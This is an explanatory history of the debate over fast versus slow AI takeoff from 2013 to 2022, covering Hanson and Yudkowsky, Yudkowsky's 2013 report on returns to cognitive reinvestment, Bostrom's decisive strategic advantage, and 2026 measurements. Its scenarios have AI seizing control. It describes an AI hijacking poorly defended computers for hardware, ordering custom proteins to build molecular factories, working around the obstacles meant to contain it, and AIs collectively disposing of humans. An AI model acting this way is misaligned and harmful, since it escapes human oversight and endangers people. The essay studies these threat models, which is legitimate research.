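# The fast versus slow AI takeoff dispute, 2013 to 2022

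## What takeoff means and where the dispute stood by 2013

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued for decades about how it would unfold. Some expect a fast or hard takeoff, also called "foom", in which one system crosses a threshold, improves itself faster than anyone can follow and leaves everybody else behind within days or weeks. Others expect a slow or soft takeoff, in which many firms build steadily better systems, so that weaker AI changes the economy before the strongest AI exists.

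The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that in a gradual takeoff, people can test systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board while there is still time. In an abrupt one, researchers must work out the theory of how to control the resulting system in advance, without trial and error.

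Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, including the ability to do science and engineering. An AGI could therefore work on designing AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 1965 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion".

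Good's explosion works by recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design, or its successor's, and the improved system carries out the next round. In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post of December 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this to owning a bond. An owner who spends the interest earns y = mt, a straight line, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth, dy/dt = my, whose solution is y = e^(mt). A reader objected in the comments that m can take any value. That is correct as far as it goes, and it means that feedback alone doesn't determine how long a takeoff lasts. At 3% a year the quantity doubles in about 23 years, and at 3% an hour in about 23 hours, though both curves have the same shape.

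### Three questions inside "fast" and "slow"

Calling a takeoff "fast" or "slow" conflates three questions: how long the transition takes, whether progress stays near its earlier trend or jumps many years ahead at once, and whether it happens inside one project or across the whole economy.

The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy in which firms run software copies of human brains and world output doubles within months. Growth is extremely fast in his model, but it is spread over many competing firms and involves nobody smarter than a present-day human. AI capability could also jump overnight in a laboratory and then take a decade to reach factories and hospitals. Or one government project could pull far ahead of everyone else without any sudden jump in its progress.

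The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration alone in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. His clock starts when a machine reaches human level and stops when one becomes radically superintelligent, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out. (Weeks fall between his categories, which is awkward, because several of the scenarios in this dispute last weeks.)

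Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took over the gradualist side of the argument in 2018, uses "slow" differently. Kokotajlo compares the two usages in a note for the research group AI Impacts. For Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so his slow takeoff includes growth roughly six times as fast as today's. Bostrom would probably call much of it "moderate". In a text from 2021, "slow takeoff" does not mean a takeoff that lasts decades.

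### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2008 in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly.

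Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in particular about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, and without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the debate e-book, Hanson put the probability below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 10%. This scenario combines the three questions above, because it requires the change to be quick, discontinuous and confined to one project. Someone could reject it by denying only one of those conditions and accepting the other two.

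Hanson opened with a thought experiment in which a company called UberTool claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements private and cycle through them quickly until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance. His real-life candidate was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team on that plan. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

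Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, and illustrated this with arithmetic. Suppose a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance. Making the tool 50% better makes the team 2.5% better, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the team's performance, the same improvement makes the team 25% better, and the process is much more likely to sustain itself. Engelbart could speed up copying and pasting, but he couldn't improve the parts of the brain that come up with good arguments. An AI rewriting its own code could in principle change all of the machinery that does its thinking. This is a good account of why Engelbart failed, but it leaves open where an early AI system would fall between 5% and 50%, and how long it would stay there.

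The reply rested on a view of history in which the process doing the improving stayed almost fixed while its products accumulated. Natural selection produced brains this way, and brains produced technology. Humans have built up centuries of science with the same brains that invented farming. Yudkowsky thought a self-redesigning AI would be the first case where the improving process was not fixed. Its improvements would then either fail to yield further improvements, so that it stalled, or yield more and more, so that its progress accelerated rapidly. He thought diminishing returns were unlikely to be balanced exactly enough to produce gradual progress at a pace comfortable for humans.

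Yudkowsky also listed sources of sudden gains that don't require self-improvement. A slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent a great many, and gain thousands of times more hardware. Processors of the day ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so an AI might think very quickly as soon as someone found the right algorithm. Humans can also do far more than chimpanzees, although the gross anatomy of their brains is similar, which might indicate a threshold. He considered this only weak evidence, because the two lineages have had millions of years to accumulate differences.

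Yudkowsky's argument about timing is weaker. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He thought it would be a coincidence if the number of steps needed to reach superintelligence fell within that fairly narrow range, so he expected a takeoff to last either less than a week or more than a century. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that humans do all the work on an AI at the start, possibly for many years, and that the AI would depend on human-built parts for some time afterwards. If people do much of the work, one would expect a takeoff to last between a week and a century.

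Yudkowsky allowed that researchers with partial insight might gradually bring an AI up to the level of an average human, though he thought a runaway cascade was more likely. He ruled out an AI that kept improving smoothly from there, past the level of a very smart human, without coming to understand its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion.

Hanson based his argument on the history of economic growth. He counted three sudden and lasting jumps in the growth rate of the world's capacities over the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming, and industry. He argued that the pioneers of each jump gained less relative to everyone else than the pioneers of the one before. All living people descend from at most a few thousand early humans. Where farming spread, the invading farmers seem to have supplied only some 20 to 50% of the later population, because the locals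 copied them soon enough. Hanson estimated that Western Europe, which started the Industrial Revolution, multiplied its share of descendants by less than 2.5. He credited the trend largely to information leaking more easily and to trade, since a region that depends on its neighbours enriches them as it grows.

So Hanson expected the next jump to be quick but shared. He thought brain emulations would probably come before hand-coded AI, and that the leading project was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. It would sell its product despite the risk of leaking secrets, because the revenue would be too large to resist. Hanson called the historical record a "useful, if weak" guide, which seems right for a sample of three. Counting descendants also makes his case look stronger. He granted that Western Europe gained more in income than in population, and that the leading nation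 might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

Much of the exchange was then about method. Hanson wanted to reason with concepts that thousands of economists had tested over decades, and he found Yudkowsky's notion of "optimization power" new and untested. He also thought it fitted the historical record poorly. If changes to the designer itself matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look about the same size. Yudkowsky answered that growth rates are the wrong measure. A new breed of wolf that hunts 20% better while burning 10% more energy can leave fewer wolves in the forest, even though the design has improved. He also objected that the economists' models all assume human brains that nobody enlarges, speeds up or rewrites, and the dispute was about exactly those changes. Both complaints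 have merit, because tested concepts are safer within the range where people tested them, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI falls within that range.

### The 2011 debate and the two cruxes

In June 2011 the two men held a ninety-minute live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. They came no closer to agreement, but they narrowed the subject. Hanson concluded that the dispute depended entirely on whether one team could find a design insight powerful enough to take it from tiny to world-dominating within a few weeks. Two underlying cruxes recurred in some form in every later round of the dispute.

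One is how much general design matters compared with accumulated knowledge. Hanson and Yudkowsky called these "architecture", the basic plan of a mind, and "content", the facts, routines and habits that fill it. Hanson compared minds to cities. A new city could have a far better street plan than New York's, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in what it has accumulated. He added that, according to the literature on innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that AI researchers mostly rearrange old architectural ideas under new names. Yudkowsky compared a mind to a telephone number. Dialling 90% of the digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90% the right person, and a mind with 90% of the human design may likewise be unable to do 90% of human work.

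Yudkowsky and Hanson both used the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence. Yudkowsky thought a small change in brain design had let humans dominate chimpanzees. Hanson credited culture, arguing that knowledge accumulated once language let humans pass it on instead of losing it at death, and that no great advance in brain design was necessary. They also disagreed about two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat concluded from Eurisko, whose architecture Yudkowsky admired, that the real obstacle was lack of knowledge, so he went on to build Cyc, a huge store of hand-entered facts. Yudkowsky observed that Cyc had never worked even as well as Eurisko. Hanson answered that Cyc might not contain enough knowledge yet, but that could be true at any stage of a failing project.

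Yudkowsky's best argument on this crux is compatible with most of Hanson's view. Even if content is nearly everything, there may be general methods for acquiring it faster, such as the scientific method. An AI with another such method could start out ignorant and still overtake everyone.

The other crux is whether one team can advance faster than the rest of the world, which Hanson thought was the point of greatest disagreement. He imagined twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, for a total gain of about a millionfold. He doubted that even this would let a single AI take over. He argued that a project working alone misses out on everyone else's improvements, while firms that share standards benefit from each other's, as carmakers and users of popular programming languages do.

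Yudkowsky accepted part of the logic, agreeing that if a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its methods yields only half a percent more progress overall. But he claimed that AI would escape this condition, because as more of the necessary work moved inside one system, more of each gain would come back to it. He also doubted that AIs could trade what they knew, because two systems that each learn about apples would form their own internal concepts, and neither could use a piece of knowledge cut out of the other. Hanson expected standards to solve that problem, as they had in other industries that began with incompatible designs.

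These two cruxes can be settled independently, although powerful architecture fits naturally with a single winner and scattered knowledge with many competitors. An important design idea might leak to every competitor within months, while one company might keep a large body of gradually accumulated knowledge on its own servers. Having many AIs also wouldn't guarantee safety. Yudkowsky noted that even if no single AI pulled ahead of the others, the AIs as a group might still leave humans behind and find it convenient to get rid of them. Hanson thought the AIs would keep the laws and institutions that held the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard for them to coordinate on exterminating humans while preserving those institutions.

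Not every reader of the e-book accepted the debaters' shared premise. One, writing at Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson on the condition that superintelligence came at all, but was surprised that he found it plausible. Hanson's focus on brain emulation looks less plausible now. Machine learning has advanced much faster, as Alexander remarks, and the later gradualists made their case without emulation.

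Neither man had put numbers on the quantities that mattered most. In 2008 Yudkowsky had declined to try because, he argued, real development would be full of bottlenecks and windfalls, and feedback would magnify each one. By 2013 he had proposed, in the technical report that closes the e-book, that each side write down its curves for what a given investment in thinking returns and say which historical observations would rule them out. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013), reviewing the e-book that October, judged the report more rigorous and systematic than the debate that led to it.

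## The 2013 report on returns on cognitive reinvestment

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the return on cognitive reinvestment without measuring it. This return is how much additional thinking ability a mind gains by spending thinking ability on better minds, hardware or algorithms. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made it the centre of the dispute. Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Yudkowsky thought this needed an argument, because each improvement a machine made to itself could be harder than the last. In *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employed him, presented the 93-page report as an explanation of one of its open problems.

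Yudkowsky asked how fast an AI could improve if it tried as hard as possible and nobody stopped it. He set aside the questions of whether governments would intervene and whether an AI might prefer to grow slowly.

### A reactor and three scenarios

Yudkowsky introduced the problem by describing the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The physicist Enrico Fermi supervised it in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, which releases more neutrons. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Adding uranium bricks raised k, because a neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered k.

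When Fermi had a rod pulled out a final twelve inches, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron output doubled every two minutes. He shut the pile down after 28 minutes, enough time for fourteen doublings, or growth of about 16,000 times. The output grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k was only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If k had been 1.0006 from the prompt neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

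The speed of growth depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as how much it returns. An AI that rewrites its own software or rents more servers can reinvest its gains quickly, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy with Fermi's nuclear pile, and he pointed out two differences. An AI might look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium doesn't try to push the cadmium rod back out. Fermi also understood uranium well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and nobody could do a comparable calculation for AI.

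The case of k below 1 is the "intelligence fizzle". Yudkowsky's argument for it is that on most interesting tasks in computer science, a linear gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work w into improving itself then gets back log(w). If it adds that gain to its original effort and repeats the process, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908, the second 6.915, and the third still 6.915 to three decimal places. Starting with a million units of work only doubles the first return, to 13.8. If returns were this low, people might build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and find it not worth the cost, since millions of copies would accomplish little more than one.

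The calculation treats w as a fixed budget. An AI that kept working would keep improving, though more and more slowly. The choice of units is also a problem. Doubling a chess program's computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points, so ratings follow the logarithmic curve. But if each additional point made a system 15% more productive as a researcher, its research output would grow as a power of its computing power, and the fizzle might not happen. Logarithmic returns on a test are therefore weak evidence for a fizzle until somebody measures how much each point adds to research productivity.

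If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, world output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, in an economy full of smart people who reinvest what they discover. Moving from human brains to computers need not change that, and any single AI would be small beside an economy of seven billion people. AI would gradually take over more of the world's cognitive work, and growth would speed up continuously, perhaps until output doubled in somewhere between a month and a year.

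With k far above 1, and short rounds, there is the "intelligence explosion" of his own view. As he had argued in 2008, humans compounded their gains with brains they could not redesign, and an AI would be free of that limit. Yudkowsky imagined one that improves its own code, acquires far more hardware, and becomes able to predict how proteins fold. It then orders custom proteins by email from commercial laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories. (Protein structure prediction turned out to be a poor marker for this stage. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached high accuracy on it in 2020 as a specialised program, with no ability to redesign itself.)

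An equation not taken from Yudkowsky's report helps distinguish the cases. Let I be the intelligence of a system that does all its own research, and suppose it grows at the rate dI/dt = I^a. When I rises by 1%, the rate of improvement rises by about a%. If I starts at 1, it grows as follows.

| Time | a = 0.5, I = (1 + t/2)² | a = 1, I = e^t | a = 1.5, I = 1/(1 − t/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
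| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | infinite at t = 2 |

With a = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last. With a = 1, the doubling time stays constant. With a = 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at t = 2, although a real system would hit some physical limit first.

A nuclear chain reaction with a fixed k above 1 always corresponds to a = 1, which is exponential growth. This is true even of a bomb, where k is around 2.3 and the doubling time is tiny. "k far above 1" can therefore mean either a short doubling time or one that keeps shrinking, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that his scenarios compress several independent dimensions into one. The unit of time in the table could be an hour or a decade, so a system with a = 0.5 and very quick rounds might outgrow human control sooner than one with a = 1.5 and slow rounds.

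### Causal models against trend lines

Yudkowsky wanted to estimate returns from the causes of growth and distrusted extrapolated trends. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, continued unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because chips improve through the work of engineers, and faster engineers should improve them more quickly.

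Yudkowsky began with a naive calculation. If computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then run on the computers they improve, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe the 36-month figure, but he did believe that progress would accelerate once the researchers ran on computers.

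Yudkowsky drew on the economist Robert Lucas for support. In the 1970s governments relied on the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the American central bank tried to exploit this trade-off, employers and workers adjusted their expectations and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that a forecast has to rest on whatever stays fixed when the policy changes. This strengthened Yudkowsky's earlier complaint that economists' models assume unaltered human brains.

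Yudkowsky also objected that people who forecast by comparison with past cases each pick a different class of cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for error.

Yudkowsky's Moore's Law example gives good reason to think that faster researchers would produce faster chips, but it leaves much open. He also noted that Intel had used exponentially growing numbers of researcher-hours to sustain the trend, and the calculation that ends at 36 months omits that growth. The proper measure is how fast research output grows relative to research effort.

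### Brains, thresholds and human groups

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was the evolution of the human brain. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he argued that most of the difference in ability, such as being able to travel to the Moon, must come from the brain's algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, the path from the early hominid *Australopithecus* to modern humans would have been much shorter.

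His own inference draws on the Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently increases total spending on it. Cheaper lighting may lead people to light so much more that their bills go up. The human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking brought little advantage, or more neurons produced little more thinking, selection would favor a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. But hominid brains grew, so he infers that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that additional thinking must have kept bringing an advantage.

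The argument is clever and probably gets the direction right, but it yields almost no numbers. Difficult childbirth may have limited head size, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, which suggests that selection for size has weakened. For AI, the argument implies that improving either hardware or software raises the returns on improving the other. Yudkowsky thought that just running a design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power might push it from k below 1 to k above 1.

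Yudkowsky also argued that evolution's returns had not fallen over time. The fossil record puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans, so there is no sign that each advance took ten times as long as the one before. Much more intense selection on brains could have hidden falling returns, but he used population genetics to argue that brain evolution would nearly have stopped if the benefit of each improvement had dropped sharply. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750 generations.

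However, the formula measures fitness rather than the thinking ability an AI needs. If hominids preferred mates who seemed slightly cleverer than their rivals, a small gain in ability could have produced a large gain in offspring. Yudkowsky accepted that this would lower the estimate of returns for AI based on evolution.

Another objection is that humans made a large gain only once. If accumulated culture explains their lead over chimpanzees, as Hanson had argued, it depended on language, which a species can't acquire twice. Yudkowsky replied that humans might be only 1% of the way past that threshold, since AIs could copy whole skills to one another. He then gave a sceptic's answer, that although a thousand beings who share 1% of what they learn might outperform a hundred million who share nothing, a thousand who share everything might not outperform a hundred million who share 1%. He admitted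 that growth records can hardly settle the matter, and argued instead that it was implausible that so young a species had already crossed every important threshold. That is a fair reason to expect more large gains, but it doesn't indicate when they would come or how large they would be.

Yudkowsky was more cautious about speed than he had been sixteen years earlier, and no longer expected faster hardware to be a key driver of an intelligence explosion. He measured speed by how many events can happen one after another. A 2013 processor could run through about 10^14 in a day, while a continuous human conversation over the last 150,000 years would contain only about 10^12 remarks. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would live through the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in under 21 hours. He ranked the returns from increasing the number of minds lowest, the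 returns from increasing their size or speed in the middle, and the returns from improving their quality highest.

One reason for caution is that fast thinkers may have to wait for slow instruments. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' thinking limits their progress, but telescopes and particle accelerators run around the clock. Yudkowsky allowed that such waiting could act like delayed neutrons in a nuclear reactor and prevent a very quick takeoff. Work that must happen in sequence can also hold back a large population of AIs. Phil Trammell argued in a 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

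Yudkowsky thought that humans, too, work badly in parallel. His evidence was a 1999 internet chess game between the champion Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 participants, who chose their moves by majority vote, with about 5,000 votes on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimated that Kasparov had roughly 10^14 synapses and the team 10^18. He later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, which substantially weakens the evidence.

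Yudkowsky's larger example was science. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. One explanation is that humans share ideas slowly and run their institutions badly, in which case an AI that copies its thoughts perfectly could overtake human science with surprisingly little computing power. Another is that the problems keep getting harder, and the AI would have the same difficulty. Yudkowsky preferred the first explanation, but the evidence he gave doesn't distinguish between them, and he described the sociology of science as not really his field.

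### From evolution's returns to an engineer's

The argument is weakest where it moves from evolution to engineering. Natural selection improved hominid minds from outside, under roughly steady pressure. Yudkowsky imagined the mind's own intelligence replacing that pressure, so that each gain would speed up the search for the next. If steady pressure had produced steady gains, those gains should accelerate as the pressure grew. So he still expected a self-improving system either to stall or to improve explosively, with little in between.

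He argued that evolution's record can be applied to engineers because improving a mind should be no harder for them than for natural selection at any point on the curve. Evolution can't plan ahead, and it has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times because useful intermediate forms are rare. An engineer, however, can picture the finished wheel and work towards it.

Even if that is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Yudkowsky's claim limits how much effort an improvement takes engineers, but a takeoff depends on how quickly that effort rises. If each step took evolution 100 units of effort, and the same steps took engineers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the engineers would need less effort than evolution for the first seven steps, even though their return per unit of effort halved with each one. A self-improving AI could fizzle out without coming near evolution's level of effort.

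Every animal was also a full trial of a brain design in the real world, so evolution had millions of trials running in parallel. Engineers have to pay for the trials that AI research depends on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. An AI that is better than humans at thinking of designs might still have to wait for computers to test them.

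The fossil record may also make intelligence look easier to produce than it is, because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers.

His claim that there is room for improvement above the human level was better supported. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and brains that evolved for life on the savanna are unlikely to be close to the best possible design for computer science. There is no known reason why progress should become harder just above human ability. But the improvement could still be slow. His argument lacked a measure of how much faster a mind can improve minds as it becomes more capable. Fossils can't provide that measure, because no hominid ever redesigned its own brain.

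### What became of the formal model

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curves, state how they relate to historical observations, and then discard the ones that history contradicts. Someone who predicted a fizzle, for example, would need a curve that lets human engineers produce decades of Moore's Law but stops an AI doing the same work. Yudkowsky announced the report as a more coherent successor to the foom debate and hoped economists would take up its open problems.

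MIRI took up the historical part almost at once, publishing Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* later in 2013. Grace examined fields such as chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning, and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that added up fairly smoothly over the years. This smoothness supports the gradualist view, although it comes from a period when humans did all the research. Calculating the returns on research would also require knowing how fast the research effort was growing.

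Economists eventually built formal models, but largely independently of the 2013 report. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature on recursive self-improvement to a 2017 paper on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and to a 2023 model of takeoff by Tom Davidson. Their bibliography lists two earlier texts by Yudkowsky but not the 2013 report.

### Measurements of the return in 2025 and 2026

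Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless pose Yudkowsky's question in a measurable form in a model they published in September 2026. Its central variable is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much computing power to train. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when efficiency rises by 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed. If the answer is below 1%, the growth rate falls towards zero. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and above 1% it accelerates by itself. These cases correspond to a < 1, a = 1 and a > 1 in the equation earlier in this section.

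Research without help from AI seems to fall below the line. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 studies of software and AI algorithms reach the same conclusion when they leave out additional feedback loops.

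The loop that could change this runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, and from there to faster research. In their calibration, it sustains an acceleration if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both estimated to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. The score is estimated to rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency. The fizzle argument assumes this logarithmic relationship, but progress can still accelerate if each point adds more than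 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

The middle factor is the exchange rate that was missing in 2013, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it. They make a rough estimate from two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Multiplying the three factors gives roughly 0.56. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, but research effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself.

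The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. A METR survey of technical workers that they cite found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. In a note that METR lists, however, Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies an uplift of more than two. The threshold is just as uncertain. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else stayed the same, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Other things have probably changed too, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calibration makes a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026 look unlikely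 but doesn't rule one out, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each additional point to be rising.

Yudkowsky's picture of a prompt explosion faces a more specific difficulty, because it requires software to improve quickly on existing hardware. He wrote in 2013 that progress in AI was mostly about software, and he considered it pointless to forecast AI from computing power alone. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures showing that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, faster than their main estimate for algorithmic progress. They also discuss a finding by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that many algorithmic advances help mainly in large training runs. An AI confined to fixed hardware might therefore invent better algorithms but be unable to benefit from them. The counterargument is that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large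 runs because their computing power kept growing, and that an AI short of hardware would look for different ones.

The model also allows for growth spurts that end on their own. Suppose training has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total cost only halves. This is a small version of the one-time gain Yudkowsky discussed in hominids, and it could happen in one part of AI research after another. An acceleration might also stay within tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and do much less for the wider economy.

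The nearest thing to a measured return curve for AI agents comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. By April 2026 the contest had credited AI agents with four recent contributions, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In July METR (2026) compared the improvements that humans and agents make in the contest for the same money. Human labour costs very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% of improvement. Cunningham, who also worked on that study, and colleagues report that agents find their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levels off after a few thousand dollars per run.

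Yudkowsky had expected AI to make better use of additional resources than human groups do, but in this contest the humans made better use of them. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run and measures agents working alone. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes, researchers usually work with AI, and METR has so far drawn only a hypothetical curve for that combination.

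## Bostrom's book and Hanson's objections, 2013 to 2015

Yudkowsky's report dealt with how fast a single AI could improve. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also asked what would happen to other projects in the meantime. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online group that read the book week by week, summarises his answer. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other assets are good enough for complete world domination. It could then form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely than a human group to take this step. One participant illustrated this with risk aversion, suggesting that the United States in 1945 would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, but that an AI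 aiming for the whole reachable universe might accept it.

Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff starts from the premise that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. After a point he called the "crossover", the system does most of this design work itself. The design effort then grows with the system's intelligence, so progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises at least as fast.

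### The gap between the leader and the next project

In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much this lead matters depends on how fast the projects grow. Suppose two projects double their capability at the same steady rate, with one six months ahead. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable.

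If growth accelerates, the gap also widens over time. If dI/dt = I^1.5 again and the follower starts 0.1 units of time late, the leader begins about 11% ahead. When the leader reaches 400, the follower is at 100, and when the leader reaches 40,000, the follower is at about 330. This is why Bostrom thought a second project could begin its takeoff before the first had finished and still end up far behind.

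The arithmetic assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom knew that ideas spread, but he thought even a rival that monitored the leader closely might need months to change its approach. A member of the reading group asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't run it. Another reader answered years later that the rival might be slow to realise its own technology was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. Those are good reasons to expect a delay of weeks or months. Such a delay would decide the outcome of a week-long takeoff but would hardly matter in a five-year one, so Bostrom's argument about the gap depends on his argument about speed.

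### Could one project outgrow the world?

In a 2014 blog post, Hanson complained that the book hardly mentioned his main objection. He still couldn't see how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could take over within weeks. He argued that everyone else is already trying to innovate as well as they can. Better software may make it easier to write still better software, but this helps one project pull ahead only if the feedback is much stronger inside the project than outside it. Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and ordering the town to bow to it.

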